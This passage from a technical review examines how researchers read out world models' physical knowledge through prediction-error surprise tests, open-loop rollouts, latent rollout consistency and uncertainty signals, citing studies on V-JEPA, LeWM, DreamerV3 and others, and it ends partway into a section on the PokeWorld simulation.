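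For a video model, prediction error takes the place of looking time. The researcher computes

$$S = E_{\text{impossible}} - E_{\text{possible}}$$

for each matched pair and counts the pair as correct if $S$ is positive. Chance is 50 per cent. Subtracting the errors removes whatever difficulty the two videos share, but not a difference in difficulty that has nothing to do with physics.

The best-known result comes from Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. They tested the video predictor V-JEPA, which had trained on ordinary videos. In the test, the model receives $C$ frames and predicts the representations of the next $M$. The surprise is

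$$S_t = \lVert p(f(V_{t:t+C})) - g(V_{t:t+C+M}) \rVert_1,$$

where $f$ encodes the context, $p$ is the predictor, and $g$ encodes the whole window and keeps only the part for the future frames. The score for a pair uses the average of $S_t$ over each video.

V-JEPA identified the impossible video in 98 per cent of pairs on IntPhys and 66 per cent on GRASP, which both use simulated scenes, and in 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage. A model that predicts pixels and two large language models that accept video did only slightly better than untrained networks. The language models had to name the impossible video in words, so their scores are not directly comparable.

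The untrained networks, which serve as a control, averaged 58.4 per cent on GRASP's videos about support, which suggests that the videos differ in superficial ways. A set of V-JEPA models smaller than the main one averaged 98.1 per cent on the same videos, so this bias explains little of their success. These models did not significantly outperform untrained networks on solidity or collisions in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel-lab. Garrido and colleagues note that the InfLevel-lab tests for gravity and solidity are impossible without an earlier clip that introduces the objects, and V-JEPA's memory is too short to include it.

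The headline scores are somewhat optimistic because, for each physical property, Garrido and colleagues chose the context length that gave the best accuracy on the test videos. They did the same for the other models, and V-JEPA still beat chance with one fixed length.

A more serious limitation is that the test only compares the two videos within each pair. For object permanence on IntPhys, the impossible video's average error exceeded its partner's by 0.0078. But the average error varied from video to video, with a standard deviation of 0.012 among impossible videos and 0.016 among possible ones. An impossible video can therefore have a higher error than its partner but a lower error than many possible videos of other scenes.

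Using each video's maximum error instead of its average helped separate impossible videos (mean 0.61) from possible ones (mean 0.577). With this measure, V-JEPA matched or beat human participants on every property in IntPhys's private test set. But the maximum also picks up error spikes from physically possible events, such as an object entering the scene, that the model can't predict from earlier frames. For IntPhys, Garrido and colleagues removed such spikes by taking the lowest error over several context lengths.

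"Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos" concludes that V-JEPA has acquired an understanding of intuitive physics without any built-in concept of an object. The results are good evidence that training made the model's prediction errors sensitive to several kinds of physical violation, but they don't show that a high error generally means the model has detected a violation.

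### The LeWorldModel tests

Maes and colleagues ran a violation-of-expectation test on LeWM, whose predictions, unlike V-JEPA's, depend on actions. They recorded its latent prediction error in three simulated environments: a dot moving between two rooms, a dot pushing a T-shaped block, and a robot arm moving a cube. Each environment had three versions of an episode. Nothing unusual happened in the first, an object abruptly changed color in the second, and one or more objects jumped to random positions in the third.

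The jumps raised LeWM's error significantly in all three environments (p < 0.01 in paired t-tests). The color changes raised it less, and not significantly. Two other world models, PLDM and DINO-WM, showed higher errors for both kinds of change in the two flat environments. With the robot arm, PLDM's increases were weaker and not consistently significant, and DINO-WM's were not significant for either change.

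Maes and colleagues take this as evidence that LeWM is more sensitive to physics than to appearance. But the jump is an easy test. Most objects move only slightly between frames, so even a model that always predicted no change would have a sudden large error when an object jumped across the room. A test of knowledge of solidity or support would need an impossible event that looks like ordinary motion.

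It is also debatable whether a model should ignore the color change. Objects don't normally change color, and Garrido and colleagues count color constancy among the physical properties a model should learn. By that standard, LeWM's weak response would be a failure.

### When the error follows the motion

The strongest test of this method is in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026). The main experiment shows the same motion in two settings, possible in one and impossible in the other.

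A simulated sphere falls towards either a solid platform or a gap in the platform, then either stops at platform height or continues to fall. Stopping is possible only if the platform is solid, and continuing to fall is possible only if there is a gap. Each of the two motions is identical in both settings.

Hristov and colleagues rendered 256 configurations of the scene, with different sphere sizes, starting positions, cameras and colors. They rendered each configuration with all four combinations of setting and motion, and each combination in three versions: the original colors, a hue shift throughout, and a hue shift from the start of the prediction period. This gave 3,072 clips. V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, received the first 12 frames of each clip and predicted representations of the other 36.

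The model's average prediction error was higher for stopping than for falling in both settings, although stopping was possible on the solid platform and impossible over the gap. A measure of physical surprise would have been higher for the impossible event in both settings. The impossible event's error was 0.0067 lower than the possible event's on the platform and 0.0069 higher over the gap. Averaging the two settings would have produced a difference close to zero and hidden both effects.

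Hristov and colleagues also used 24 separate configurations to choose an error threshold, then applied it unchanged to the 256. A false alarm is a possible event with an error above the threshold, and a miss is an impossible event with an error below it.

| Setting | Possible event | False alarms | Misses | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Stopping | 100% | 45.7% | 27.1% | 0.083 |
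| Gap | Falling | 37.9% | 0.8% | 80.7% | 0.882 |
| Both, weighted equally | – | 69.0% | 23.2% | 53.9% | 0.499 |

Prediction error had an AUROC of 0.882 on the gap, but on the platform it ranked the events in almost exactly the wrong order. Someone who tested only the gap would probably have concluded that the model understood support.

In each setting, the model received the same 12 frames before both outcomes, so it made a single prediction, which was closer to the falling outcome. There are at least two explanations. The model may have expected the sphere to fall whatever was underneath, in which case the error measured its expectation correctly, but the expectation was wrong for the platform. Alternatively, the representation of a stopped sphere may be further from the model's typical predictions, whatever the model expected. The error doesn't show which explanation is right. Under either,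 a higher error for an impossible event isn't enough to show that the model knows why the event is impossible.

The experiment covers one family of simulated scenes, and Hristov and colleagues don't claim that the model lacks physical knowledge. The result is still a strong counterexample because the reversal also appeared when they shifted the hue of the whole clip. A separate study of filmed impossible events, *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026), likewise found that V-JEPA 2's error followed the amount of motion and never the moment people found surprising.

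### Six checks

Hristov and colleagues propose six checks for anyone who wants to interpret prediction error as physical surprise.

| Check | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | A linear probe classifies events as possible or impossible in scenes held out from training | 57.9% accuracy for V-JEPA 2 on the IntPhys2 videos, with chance at 50% |
| Geometry | How far, and in which directions, changes of appearance and physics move the representation at each layer | A hue change moved it by 57% of the typical distance between unrelated videos at the first layer and 8% at the last |
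| Action | The same observed outcome with the correct or an incorrect action | Incorrect actions raised the error in all three action-conditioned models |
| Appearance and static content | The original clip against a recolored one or a single repeated frame | Both changes altered the error |
| Physical validity | Possible and impossible events under different motions and appearances | The impossible event had the lower error on the solid platform |
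| Calibration | A fixed threshold applied to new scenes | 53.9% balanced accuracy |

The first two checks concern what the representation contains and how it is organised. The others concern the prediction error, but only the last two directly test whether the error can separate possible events from impossible ones. For example, passing the action check shows that the predictor uses the action, but not that a large error means something impossible has happened.

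The probe result shows that V-JEPA 2's representation contained some information about whether an event was possible. A probe on a pixel-predicting model scored 49.2 per cent, and one on simple image statistics scored 50.0 per cent. V-JEPA 2's advantage was modest, and with only the unaltered videos its score fell to 54.8 per cent, which was not clearly better than the image statistics. Hristov and colleagues also ran this probe on different videos from those with the falling sphere, so the result doesn't show that the representation correctly classified the events that prediction error ranked wrongly.

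Hristov and colleagues took 192 videos of colliding objects, falling dominoes and objects pushed by water, cut them into windows of 16 frames, and replaced every frame in a window with its first, middle or last one. The frozen versions had a higher average error than the originals, even though nothing moves in them and their future should be trivial to predict. In a typical video, about 84 per cent of the original windows had an error no higher than the average for their frozen versions. This may be because frozen clips are rare in training, or because the model uses motion to encode what it sees. In this test, the encoder processed the whole window before the model predicted part of it, so the result doesn't carry over directly to forecasts from past frames alone.

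Changing the hue of a whole window lowered the error slightly on average, but changing the color of the target image raised it in the action-conditioned models. In one matched comparison on the block-pushing task, recoloring added 0.050 to DINO-WM's error, while reversing the action added 0.003. Recoloring also raised the error more than reversing the action did in LeWM and a third model, JEPA-WM.

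This makes the weak response to color in the LeWorldModel tests less reassuring, since an increase can be real without being statistically significant. Hristov and colleagues also found that LeWM's error depended on which color they used. In 233 of 256 episodes, painting the block the agent's shade of blue gave a higher error than painting it an orange equally different from its original color. Some of this sensitivity may be useful, because color shows which object is the agent in this environment.

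### Measuring the error where the violation is

Most violation-of-expectation tests average the error over the whole image and many frames. Whether the model passes could then depend more on a shadow in one corner than on the impossible event. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) addresses this by measuring the error only where and when the violation is visible.

They compare the outlines of the relevant object in the possible and the impossible video. The violation begins at the first frame where the outlines differ, and its region consists of the pixels that belong to the object in only one video. They map this region onto the patches that V-JEPA uses, each covering 16 × 16 pixels and two frames. This gives a global score over all predicted patches, a temporal score over all patches during the violation, and a local score over only the patches that contain the violation.

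They trained one of their models, a V-JEPA, on video from head-mounted cameras worn by young children, and tested an early version of it on 150 pairs from the Physical Concepts dataset. The verdicts from the global and local scores differed on 43 pairs, or 28.7 per cent.

| | Local score correct | Local score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Global score correct | 47 | 19 |
| Global score wrong | 24 | 60 |

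The 19 pairs in the top right cell are the most worrying for the usual method. On these pairs, the model passed because of errors elsewhere in the video, while its error at the violation would have given the wrong answer. But the local score was correct on only 71 pairs in total and the global score on 66, both below chance. The example shows that the scores can disagree, but not that the model understood the events better than its global score suggested.

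In other models, localising the score could raise or lower accuracy. On videos that test whether objects move along continuous paths, accuracy fell from about 80 to 54 per cent for a V-JEPA trained on another set of children's videos, but rose from about 68 to 73 per cent for a much larger V-JEPA trained on internet videos. The first model's apparent success therefore depended heavily on errors outside the violation.

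Agreement between the scores is not evidence of understanding either. In the model that Xu and Cai trained themselves, the scores agreed on about 89 per cent of pairs before training, 59 per cent partway through and 89 per cent at the end, but the model's final accuracy on Physical Concepts was still near 50 per cent.

Localising the error answers only part of Hristov and colleagues' objection. It removes irrelevant differences elsewhere in the scene, but a stopping sphere and a falling sphere differ exactly where the violation is visible. If the model finds one motion harder to predict, the local score will include that difficulty. In one of Xu and Cai's IntPhys examples, three models had a higher error for the possible event even inside the violation region. They suspect the cause was an object that moved only in the possible video. To test this, researchers would need to combine local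 scores with a design like the sphere experiment, where each motion is possible in one setting and impossible in the other.

### Surprise in a running agent

The local score also lacks one of the main advantages of prediction error, because it requires object outlines and a matched video. Ordinary prediction error can be computed without these, and without the labels that a probe needs, as soon as the next observation arrives, so an agent can use it while acting.

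An agent needs some way to decide how much surprise is too much. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, derive a limit from the model itself, so that nobody has to choose a threshold by hand. Write $q_t$ for the usual posterior $q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$ and $h_0$ for an empty history. Their detector flags an observation when it violates

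$$\mathrm{KL}(q_t \Vert p(z_t \mid h_t)) \le \mathrm{KL}(q_t \Vert p(z_t \mid h_0)) - \mathrm{KL}(q_t \Vert q(z_t \mid h_0, x_t)).$$

The left side is the ordinary surprise. The right side measures how much the current image improves an estimate of the state made without any history. In familiar conditions, the left side is small because the model predicts the state well from its history, and the right side is large because the image is informative. After a change in the environment, such as lava appearing in a grid world or the cars in an Atari game becoming invisible, the left side tends to rise and the right side tends to fall.

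Early in training, the rule flags every observation as new because the prior is still poor. A flag therefore shows that the model and the environment don't match, but not which of them is unusual. That may be enough for deciding whether to stop a robot and call an operator.

In December 2025, Zollicoffer and colleagues used surprise to decide which observations a DreamerV3 agent should trust. They tested this in the CARLA driving simulator and a set of robot navigation tasks, while corrupting the agent's sensors with noise, glare, flicker and delays. The KL divergence rose with the intensity of the noise in every environment.

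When an agent has several sensors, the method looks for the subset with the lowest KL divergence between posterior and prior, and the agent acts on the resulting state. Sensors are randomly dropped during training so that a missing input doesn't itself cause surprise. With up to five corrupted sensors in CARLA, this agent kept higher rewards than an ordinary DreamerV3 agent, one trained on noisy data, and one trained with missing sensors but unable to choose which sensors to use. At least one sensor always worked in these tests, and delayed images still reduced performance in every driving task.

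A weakness of choosing the lowest KL divergence is that a sensor that adds no new information looks trustworthy, because it leaves the posterior close to the prior. If a pedestrian steps into the road and only the front camera can see them, that camera will produce the most surprise and the agent may ignore it. A version of the method lets the designer specify sensors that the agent must always use, which would reduce this risk.

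For agents with a single camera, Zollicoffer and colleagues use reconstruction error instead. The agent rejects an image if this error is more than five standard deviations above its normal average. It then continues from its own predicted state until an acceptable image arrives. They compute the error with an empty history, so it depends on whether the image looks familiar, not on whether the agent expected it. An otherwise ordinary image with a pedestrian in it should pass this test, but an image whited out by glare should fail.

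## Open-loop rollouts

Prediction error usually tests a model one step at a time, because each new observation corrects the state before the next prediction. An open-loop rollout removes those corrections, so it shows how far ahead the model can predict accurately. This matters most for agents that plan with the model or learn from trajectories it generates.

### The procedure

The researcher first runs the model on real observations and actions to infer a starting state, then withholds further observations and lets the model continue from its own predictions. The actions usually come from a recorded episode, so the rest of the recording shows what actually happened.

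A decoder can turn each imagined state into an image to compare with the real frame, or a probe can turn it into a physical quantity such as the pole's angle. The researcher can also compare the imagined state directly with the inferred one, as latent rollout consistency does.

Small errors can grow quickly in a rollout. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest error the model makes in a single step from a correct state, and let $L$ be the largest factor by which its transition can stretch the difference between two states. If $e_k$ is the error after $k$ steps, then $e_{k+1} \le L e_k + \epsilon$, and so

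$$e_H \le \epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the error after 30 steps can reach 1.64 if $L$ is 1.1, but only 0.10 if $L$ is 0.9. A low one-step error is therefore weak evidence that a long rollout will be accurate.

An average error over random starting states can hide groups of similar states that the model predicts badly. *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) searched 12,016 valid starting arrangements of a block-pushing task for ones that LeWM predicts badly. Random search found an arrangement above a fixed error threshold in 10.9 per cent of runs of 64 tries, while the paper's guided search did so in 54.7 per cent. In a similar test on a smaller grid, arrangements close to the worst ones had an average error of 1.252, compared with 0.546 for those close to randomly chosen ones.

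### When the agent's policy picks the actions

The researcher can also let the agent's policy choose an action from each imagined state instead of replaying recorded actions. Dreamer trains its actor on rollouts of this kind, and they are the natural choice for forecasting what an agent will do. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) compares both kinds of rollout with one-step predictions from states that the model has just updated with a real observation.

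| Procedure | State used for each prediction | Actions | Source of the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step predictions | Inferred from real observations | Chosen from inferred states | The real episode |
| Replayed rollout | Imagined | Copied from a real episode | The real episode |
| Policy-driven rollout | Imagined | Chosen from imagined states | A new simulation with the imagined actions |

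Berger and colleagues call the policy-driven version "closed-loop" because the policy reacts to the imagined states, although no observation arrives there either.

Once the policy chooses an action that differs from the recorded one, the recording no longer shows the right outcome. The researcher has to reset the simulator to the starting state and carry out the imagined actions from there. This can rarely be done precisely on a physical robot.

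The policy also affects which errors appear. In a replayed rollout, the recorded actions may no longer suit the imagined state once it has drifted. For example, a push that steadied the real pole may topple the imagined one. In a policy-driven rollout, the policy would steady the imagined pole, so the sequence can remain coherent even after it has diverged from the real episode.

### Faithful world models

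Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use rollouts to test a formal definition of a good world model. They consider deterministic environments, where $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows state $s$ after action $a$. Let $r(s)$ be the internal state that the model infers when the environment is in state $s$, and let $F$ be the model's learned transition. The model is faithful if

$$F(r(s), a) = r(T(s,a)) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a,$$

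and if different environment states always have different internal states, so that $r$ is injective. The first condition means that it makes no difference whether the environment takes a step and the model then infers the new state, or the model infers the old state and then imagines the step. The second condition means that the internal state keeps everything about the environment's state.

If the first condition holds for one step, it holds for any number of steps. For two steps,

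$$F(F(r(s),a),a') = F(r(T(s,a)),a') = r(T(T(s,a),a')).$$

A faithful model's rollout would therefore match the states it infers from real observations indefinitely.

Both conditions are needed because a collapsed model satisfies the first one trivially. In this notation, the internal state is a function of the current environment state, so a model that receives images needs enough earlier frames to infer speeds.

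### Computing latent rollout consistency

Latent rollout consistency (LRC) measures how nearly a model meets the first condition. For each coordinate of the internal state, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compute $R^2$ across episodes at a fixed number of steps, then average the coordinates in proportion to their variance. This simplifies to

$$
\mathrm{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \sum_i \bigl(m^{(i)}_{H,j} - \hat m^{(i)}_{H,j}\bigr)^2}{\sum_j \sum_i \bigl(m^{(i)}_{H,j} - \bar m_{H,j}\bigr)^2},
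$$

where $i$ numbers the episodes and $j$ the coordinates, $m$ is the inferred state, $\hat m$ the imagined one, and $\bar m$ the average of $m$ across episodes. As with any $R^2$, a perfect score is 1, or 100 per cent.

Variables with more variance count more toward the LRC. Suppose position accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in a model's state and speed for 5 per cent. If the model predicts position perfectly but predicts speed no better than always guessing the average speed, its LRC is still 95 per cent.

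Partial collapse can raise LRC in the same way. For example, a model that encoded only the floor's color, which is constant within each episode, could have a perfect LRC without representing anything that moves. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also train nonlinear probes for each physical quantity. High probe scores support the second condition, but they can't prove that no two environment states share an internal state.

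DreamerV3's rollouts involve random draws, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider average 500 rollouts from the same starting state before computing LRC. In a random environment, even a perfect model can have an LRC below 1. If it could not predict 30 per cent of the variance, for example, the average of its rollouts would have an LRC of 0.7, but a single rollout would score only 0.4 on average because its own random variation would add to the error.

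### Three corruption tests

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider deliberately degraded a perfect world model to find out which measures detect which faults. Their planner had to swing up the pole in CartPole, using the true simulator as its world model. At each decision, it tried 50 random action sequences in the simulator and carried out the first action of the best one. They added noise to either the simulated transitions or the inferred state.

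| Fault | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | LRC at 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy transitions, state in ordinary coordinates | $R^2$ of 1 | $R^2$ of 1 | Falls | Falls with LRC |
| Noisy transitions, state in nonlinear coordinates | Poor even without noise | $R^2$ of 1 | Falls | Falls with LRC |
| Exact transitions, noisy encoder | High | High | Collapses | Can stay high |

In the first test, as in the example of the hidden bit and the door, the probes miss the fault because they never run the transition.

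The second test adds the invertible nonlinear transformation that makes linear probes fail even without noise. The linear probe's low score is therefore not evidence of the damage, but reward still depends on the quality of the rollouts.

In the third test, the LRC is low even though the transitions are exact, because each rollout starts from a slightly wrong state and CartPole's dynamics magnify the error. The planner can still do well, probably because it infers the state again before each decision. A low LRC therefore shows that the encoder and the transition together are not faithful, but a researcher needs other evidence to tell which one is inaccurate.

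### High rewards without faithful rollouts

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then applied these measures to DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM in three simple control tasks: CartPole, a pendulum, and a two-jointed arm that reaches for a target. They trained each model with four random seeds, once on images and once on the true physical state. For evaluation, they recorded 1,000 episodes of 100 steps with a random policy.

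DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could solve the tasks from images despite a low LRC. Their rollouts were often inaccurate after a few steps. The accuracy of image-based rollouts, averaged over the three models, soon approached that of a baseline that predicts no change. Probing revealed much less error in the inferred states. In most conditions, position errors were 0 to 7 per cent of the control probe's error, and velocity errors were 3 to 22 per cent. Velocity errors were consistently higher for models trained on images than for models trained on the physical state.

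The results for CartPole show how differently the models respond to images:

| Model | LRC at 10 steps, physical state | LRC at 10 steps, images | Velocity error, physical state | Velocity error, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| LeWM | 100.0% | 96.7% | 0.7% | 10.2% |

LeWM's rollouts were by far the most consistent, yet its reward from images was only 151, compared with 757 from the physical state. Accurate short rollouts are not enough to swing up the pole. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider point out that this takes coordinated actions over much longer than 30 steps, which last less than a second.

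The comparison between models is also slightly uneven. Half of LeWM's training data came from the same random policy as the evaluation data, while DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from data collected by their own policies. Their image-based rollouts might be better in situations those policies reach. Unfamiliar data can't fully explain the results, though, because the versions trained on the physical state had high LRCs on the same episodes.

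Missing velocities are part of the problem. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained new versions of the models that received the true velocities along with the images while inferring the state, but not during the rollout. TD-MPC2's LRC at 10 steps rose from 29.6 to 80.8 per cent, and LeWM's from 96.7 to 99.6 per cent. DreamerV3's fell to 37.9 per cent, possibly because the velocities reached its posterior but not its prior.

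Better rollouts did not reliably bring more reward. Among the versions that used a single image and the true velocities, TD-MPC2 had an LRC of only 5.0 per cent at 30 steps but a reward of 865, while LeWM had an LRC of 94.4 per cent and a reward of 195. TD-MPC2 also learns a policy and a value function, which may contain predictive information that its explicit transition model lacks. LeWM has neither, so its planner depends entirely on the imagined states and the cost function that scores them.

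The other difficulty is that an image is a complicated nonlinear function of the physical state. To isolate this effect, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained LeWM on the true CartPole state after passing it through up to three invertible nonlinear layers. These layers preserve all the information, but both LRC and reward fell as more were added, and the planner solved the task only with one layer or none. The model therefore struggles with images partly because it fails to learn a good encoding of information it already receives.

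### When the decoder fails instead of the model

LRC compares internal states directly, but people need a decoder or probe to interpret most rollouts. Researchers usually train the decoder or probe on states that the model inferred from real observations. Imagined states can drift away from these, and a decoder may then fail even if the imagined states still contain the right information. A blurred or incorrect picture therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the dynamics are bad.

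*Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) studies this problem with a model of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes a chaotic one-dimensional wave pattern. The model has no agent, but it has the usual encoder, transition and decoder. In standard training, the decoder received only states at most one predicted step from an observation. Shah and Shrestha added a loss that also trained the decoder to reconstruct the true pattern from states deep in a rollout. With the same number of parameters, the prediction error then took 6.97 time units to cross a fixed threshold, up from 3.87.

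The decoder accounts for part of that gain. Shah and Shrestha measured how far each imagined state was from the correct one, as a fraction of the typical distance between unrelated states. For states at the same distance, 0.3, the decoded error was 0.38 with standard training and 0.28 with the new loss. But the new loss also trained the transition and encoder, and the imagined states drifted less. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each part.

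Researchers can check the probe by testing it on states encoded from real observations. In a navigation task with two rooms, Shi and colleagues found that changing LeWM's starting position raised its forecast error from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels, while the probe's error on encoded real states rose only from 1.13 to 1.66 pixels. This rules out the explanation that the probe is simply bad at reading positions in that part of the room. It doesn't fully rule out the decoder problem, because the imagined states may differ from any that the encoder produces.

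A researcher could instead freeze the model and train a new probe on imagined states, using the real outcomes as labels. If this probe succeeds where the original failed, the information was present in a different form. But the new probe might also correct a consistent mistake. If the imagined cart always lags 5 centimeters behind the real one, the probe can learn to add 5 centimeters, and the faulty rollout will look accurate. Because the two probes measure different things, both results are worth reporting.

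In *STARWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) trained probes on newly inferred states and on states after 15 imagined steps. Their test environment shows a shape on a random video background. The agent's actions change the shape's form, size and color, while its position is random at every step. DreamerV3's state encoded the position almost perfectly, although this was useless for prediction. But probe accuracy for form collapsed during the rollout. The result can't show whether the model forgot the original form or applied the actions incorrectly, because the correct answer after 15 steps depends on both the original form and the actions. Zhang and colleagues designed their own model to reconstruct only the parts of the image that are predictable or respond to actions, and its accuracy for form, size and color remained nearly perfect.

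### A test of imagined against real futures

Imagined states can also be about as informative as real ones. In *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied robot-control models that generate actions together with a prediction of the resulting scene. They tried several slightly different actions from a saved simulator state and recorded which led to success. They then trained linear probes to rank the actions, using the model's activations for either the imagined scene or the real scene that followed.

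Before collecting the data, Gao and colleagues decided to count the two as equivalent if their rank correlations with success differed by at most 0.15. On one benchmark, the difference for the model Cosmos Policy was 0.04 in favor of the imagined scene (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.13). A second model, Streaming-WAM, met this criterion on two sets of starting states.

However, the margin is generous. The correlations for imagined scenes were only 0.20 to 0.26 for Cosmos Policy in the conditions that reached significance, and 0.16 for Streaming-WAM on the larger set, so a loss of 0.15 would remove most of the correlation. The predictions also covered only a single short block of actions, so the result provides little evidence about long rollouts.

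Because the model receives the candidate action before it predicts the future scene, a probe might read the action instead of its predicted effect. Gao and colleagues tested this for Cosmos Policy by comparing activations at the future-scene positions with those at the action position. The correlations were 0.23 for the future scene and 0.15 for the action. After they removed what the action position could explain, the future scene still had a correlation of 0.11. In the reverse test, the action position's correlation fell to 0.02. The predicted scene therefore contained information about the action's consequences that the action's encoding did not.

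### Rollouts that drift toward familiar states

A rollout can also look convincing and be wrong. Berger and colleagues found this in agents with recurrent state-space models on four simulated tasks, including running, hopping and balancing a pole. They started 50-step policy-driven rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar states, then carried out the imagined actions in the simulator.

Berger and colleagues first compared the shapes of the recurrent state-space model's rollouts with those of a model that predicts joint positions and speeds directly. From an unfamiliar start, the direct model's predictions became unstable, which makes the failure obvious. The recurrent state-space model drifted back toward states that were common in its training data, which they call attractor behavior. They observed this in two-dimensional projections of their best training runs and treat it as a qualitative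 observation, not a proven mechanism.

The error measurements are stronger evidence. The gap between body positions decoded from imagined states and those in the simulator kept growing, whether or not the starting state was familiar. The decoder problem could contribute to this gap, but less if the imagined states stay close to those in the training data.

Berger and colleagues trained five networks to predict the next state and used their disagreement, the usual warning signal, as a measure of uncertainty. Disagreement did not grow with the error. It stayed low throughout rollouts from familiar starts, and in rollouts from unfamiliar starts it began high but quickly fell to the same level. Some decline was expected, because the researchers had chosen the unfamiliar starts for their high disagreement, but this can't explain why disagreement stayed low while the error grew.

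Suppose a running robot has stumbled, and after a few steps the model wrongly predicts that it is upright again. Every later step of the rollout is familiar, so the five networks make similar predictions, and those predictions would be right for an upright robot. The error occurred earlier, when the model predicted the recovery, and disagreement about the next step doesn't measure it.

Policy-driven rollouts also predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. One-step predictions from updated states did not overestimate reward. The rollouts probably did because a trained agent spends much of its time doing well, so the familiar states are also rewarding ones. Dreamer's actor learns from these predicted rewards, so whether the error comes from the transition or from the reward head, the agent could learn to rely on recoveries that occur only in imagined rollouts.

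### Warning signals when no observation arrives

Prediction error is unavailable during a rollout because it requires the next observation. Any warning of an error has to come from the imagined state, the action and the model's prediction.

*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* compares seventeen such signals with a new one called doubt. Eleven of the seventeen work before an observation arrives. Some measure how spread out the prediction is, some how far the state is from the training data, and others how much several versions of a model disagree.

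Doubt requires a change to the model itself. A standard prediction head outputs probabilities, which don't show how much experience lies behind them. The modified head, used in a model called LucidWM, also outputs an amount of evidence $S$ for each transition, and its doubt is

$$u = \frac{W}{W + S},$$

with a lower limit of 0.01. With the constant $W$ set to 2, eight units of evidence give a doubt of 0.2, and no evidence gives a doubt of 1. An extra training loss reduces the evidence wherever the observed transitions don't support it. The entropy of the prediction can't make this distinction. It is high for a fair die even after a million rolls, and it can be low for a combination of state and action that the model has never encountered.

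In the main test without observations, the model predicted a future twice, once with sensible actions and once with random ones. The table gives the ratio of each signal's value with random actions to its value with sensible ones, for a simulated running robot. A signal that doesn't respond to the change in actions has a ratio of 1.

| Signal | DreamerV3 | R2-Dreamer | EMERALD | OC-STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
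| Doubt, in the modified model | 2.33 | 2.76 | 3.67 | 4.30 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 1.14 | 1.01 | 1.42 | 2.21 |
| Mahalanobis distance from training states | 1.10 | 1.17 | 2.58 | 1.12 |
| Disagreement among five prediction heads | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.72 | 2.18 |
| Variation under random dropout | 1.04 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 2.95 |

Doubt had the highest ratio in all 16 combinations of model and task. The other signals depended heavily on the model. Dropout, which switches off random units and measures how much the prediction changes, worked well in OC-STORM but much less well in EMERALD, where random actions made the predictions look more certain.

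These ratios don't show how well a signal separates good predictions from bad ones. A signal that rises by only 14 per cent could reliably flag bad predictions if it normally varies by 1 per cent. Random actions are an imperfect stand-in for error, since a model might predict their effects correctly. Doubt can't be measured this way in an existing agent, because the same formula responded weakly or in the wrong direction when applied to an unmodified model.

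In one experiment, random-action rollouts from both DreamerV3 and LucidWM moved far from the states in their training data, which seems to conflict with the drift toward familiar states. The difference may come from the actions, since a trained policy keeps choosing actions that suit familiar situations. LucidWM's uncertainty estimate rose as its rollouts moved away, while the same measure stayed flat in DreamerV3.

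To keep a record of earlier uncertainty, LucidWM multiplies its trust in each step along the rollout:

$$C_n = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{1 - u_k}{1 - 0.01}.$$

If the doubt is 0.40 at steps 3 and 4 and at its minimum at every other step, trust falls to 0.37 at step 4 and stays there, even if the rollout returns to familiar states. This addresses the weakness that Berger and colleagues found in ensemble disagreement, provided that doubt rises when the model first goes wrong. If the first wrong transition looks well supported, trust stays high.

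*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* tests more directly whether low trust identifies inaccurate predictions. In each run, the researchers generated 15-step rollouts from 480 real states, then discarded the fifth of imagined steps with the worst score on each signal. Among steps at the same depth, discarding the least trusted ones reduced the average error of the rest by up to 23 per cent, while using entropy helped very little in two of three tasks. Across all depths, discarding the latest steps worked as well as using trust or entropy.

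## Experiments that apply several readouts to one model

When two readouts come from different models, any disagreement between them could be due to the models. Three studies avoid this problem by applying several readouts to the same model or to closely matched versions of it. In all three, using only one readout could have led a researcher to the wrong conclusion.

### PokeWorld: mass, drag and stiffness

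PokeWorld is the simulation in which Tan and colleagues have a robot finger push objects of unknown mass, drag and stiffness. The objects look identical, and each episode uses new values. An object's velocity $\mathbf v$ follows

$$m\,\dot{\mathbf v} = k\,d^{3/2}\,\mathbf n - \gamma m\,\mathbf v + \mathbf f_w,$$

where $m$ is the mass, $\gamma$ the drag, $k$ the stiffness, $d$ the depth to which the finger presses into the object, $\mathbf n$ the direction of contact and $\mathbf f_w$ the force from the walls.

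Each parameter affects a different part of the data. A gliding object slows down at a rate set by its drag, whatever its mass: $|\mathbf v(t)| = |\mathbf v(0)|\,e^{-\gamma t}$. Mass determines how much a push changes the object's speed. Stiffness determines the height and duration of the force peak when the finger hits the object, but it hardly changes where the object goes.

The recovery reference for drag is only 0.41 on windows that include contact, even when it uses every sensor, because these windows rarely contain a free glide. On pure glides, it reaches 0.99 using only the object's path in the images.

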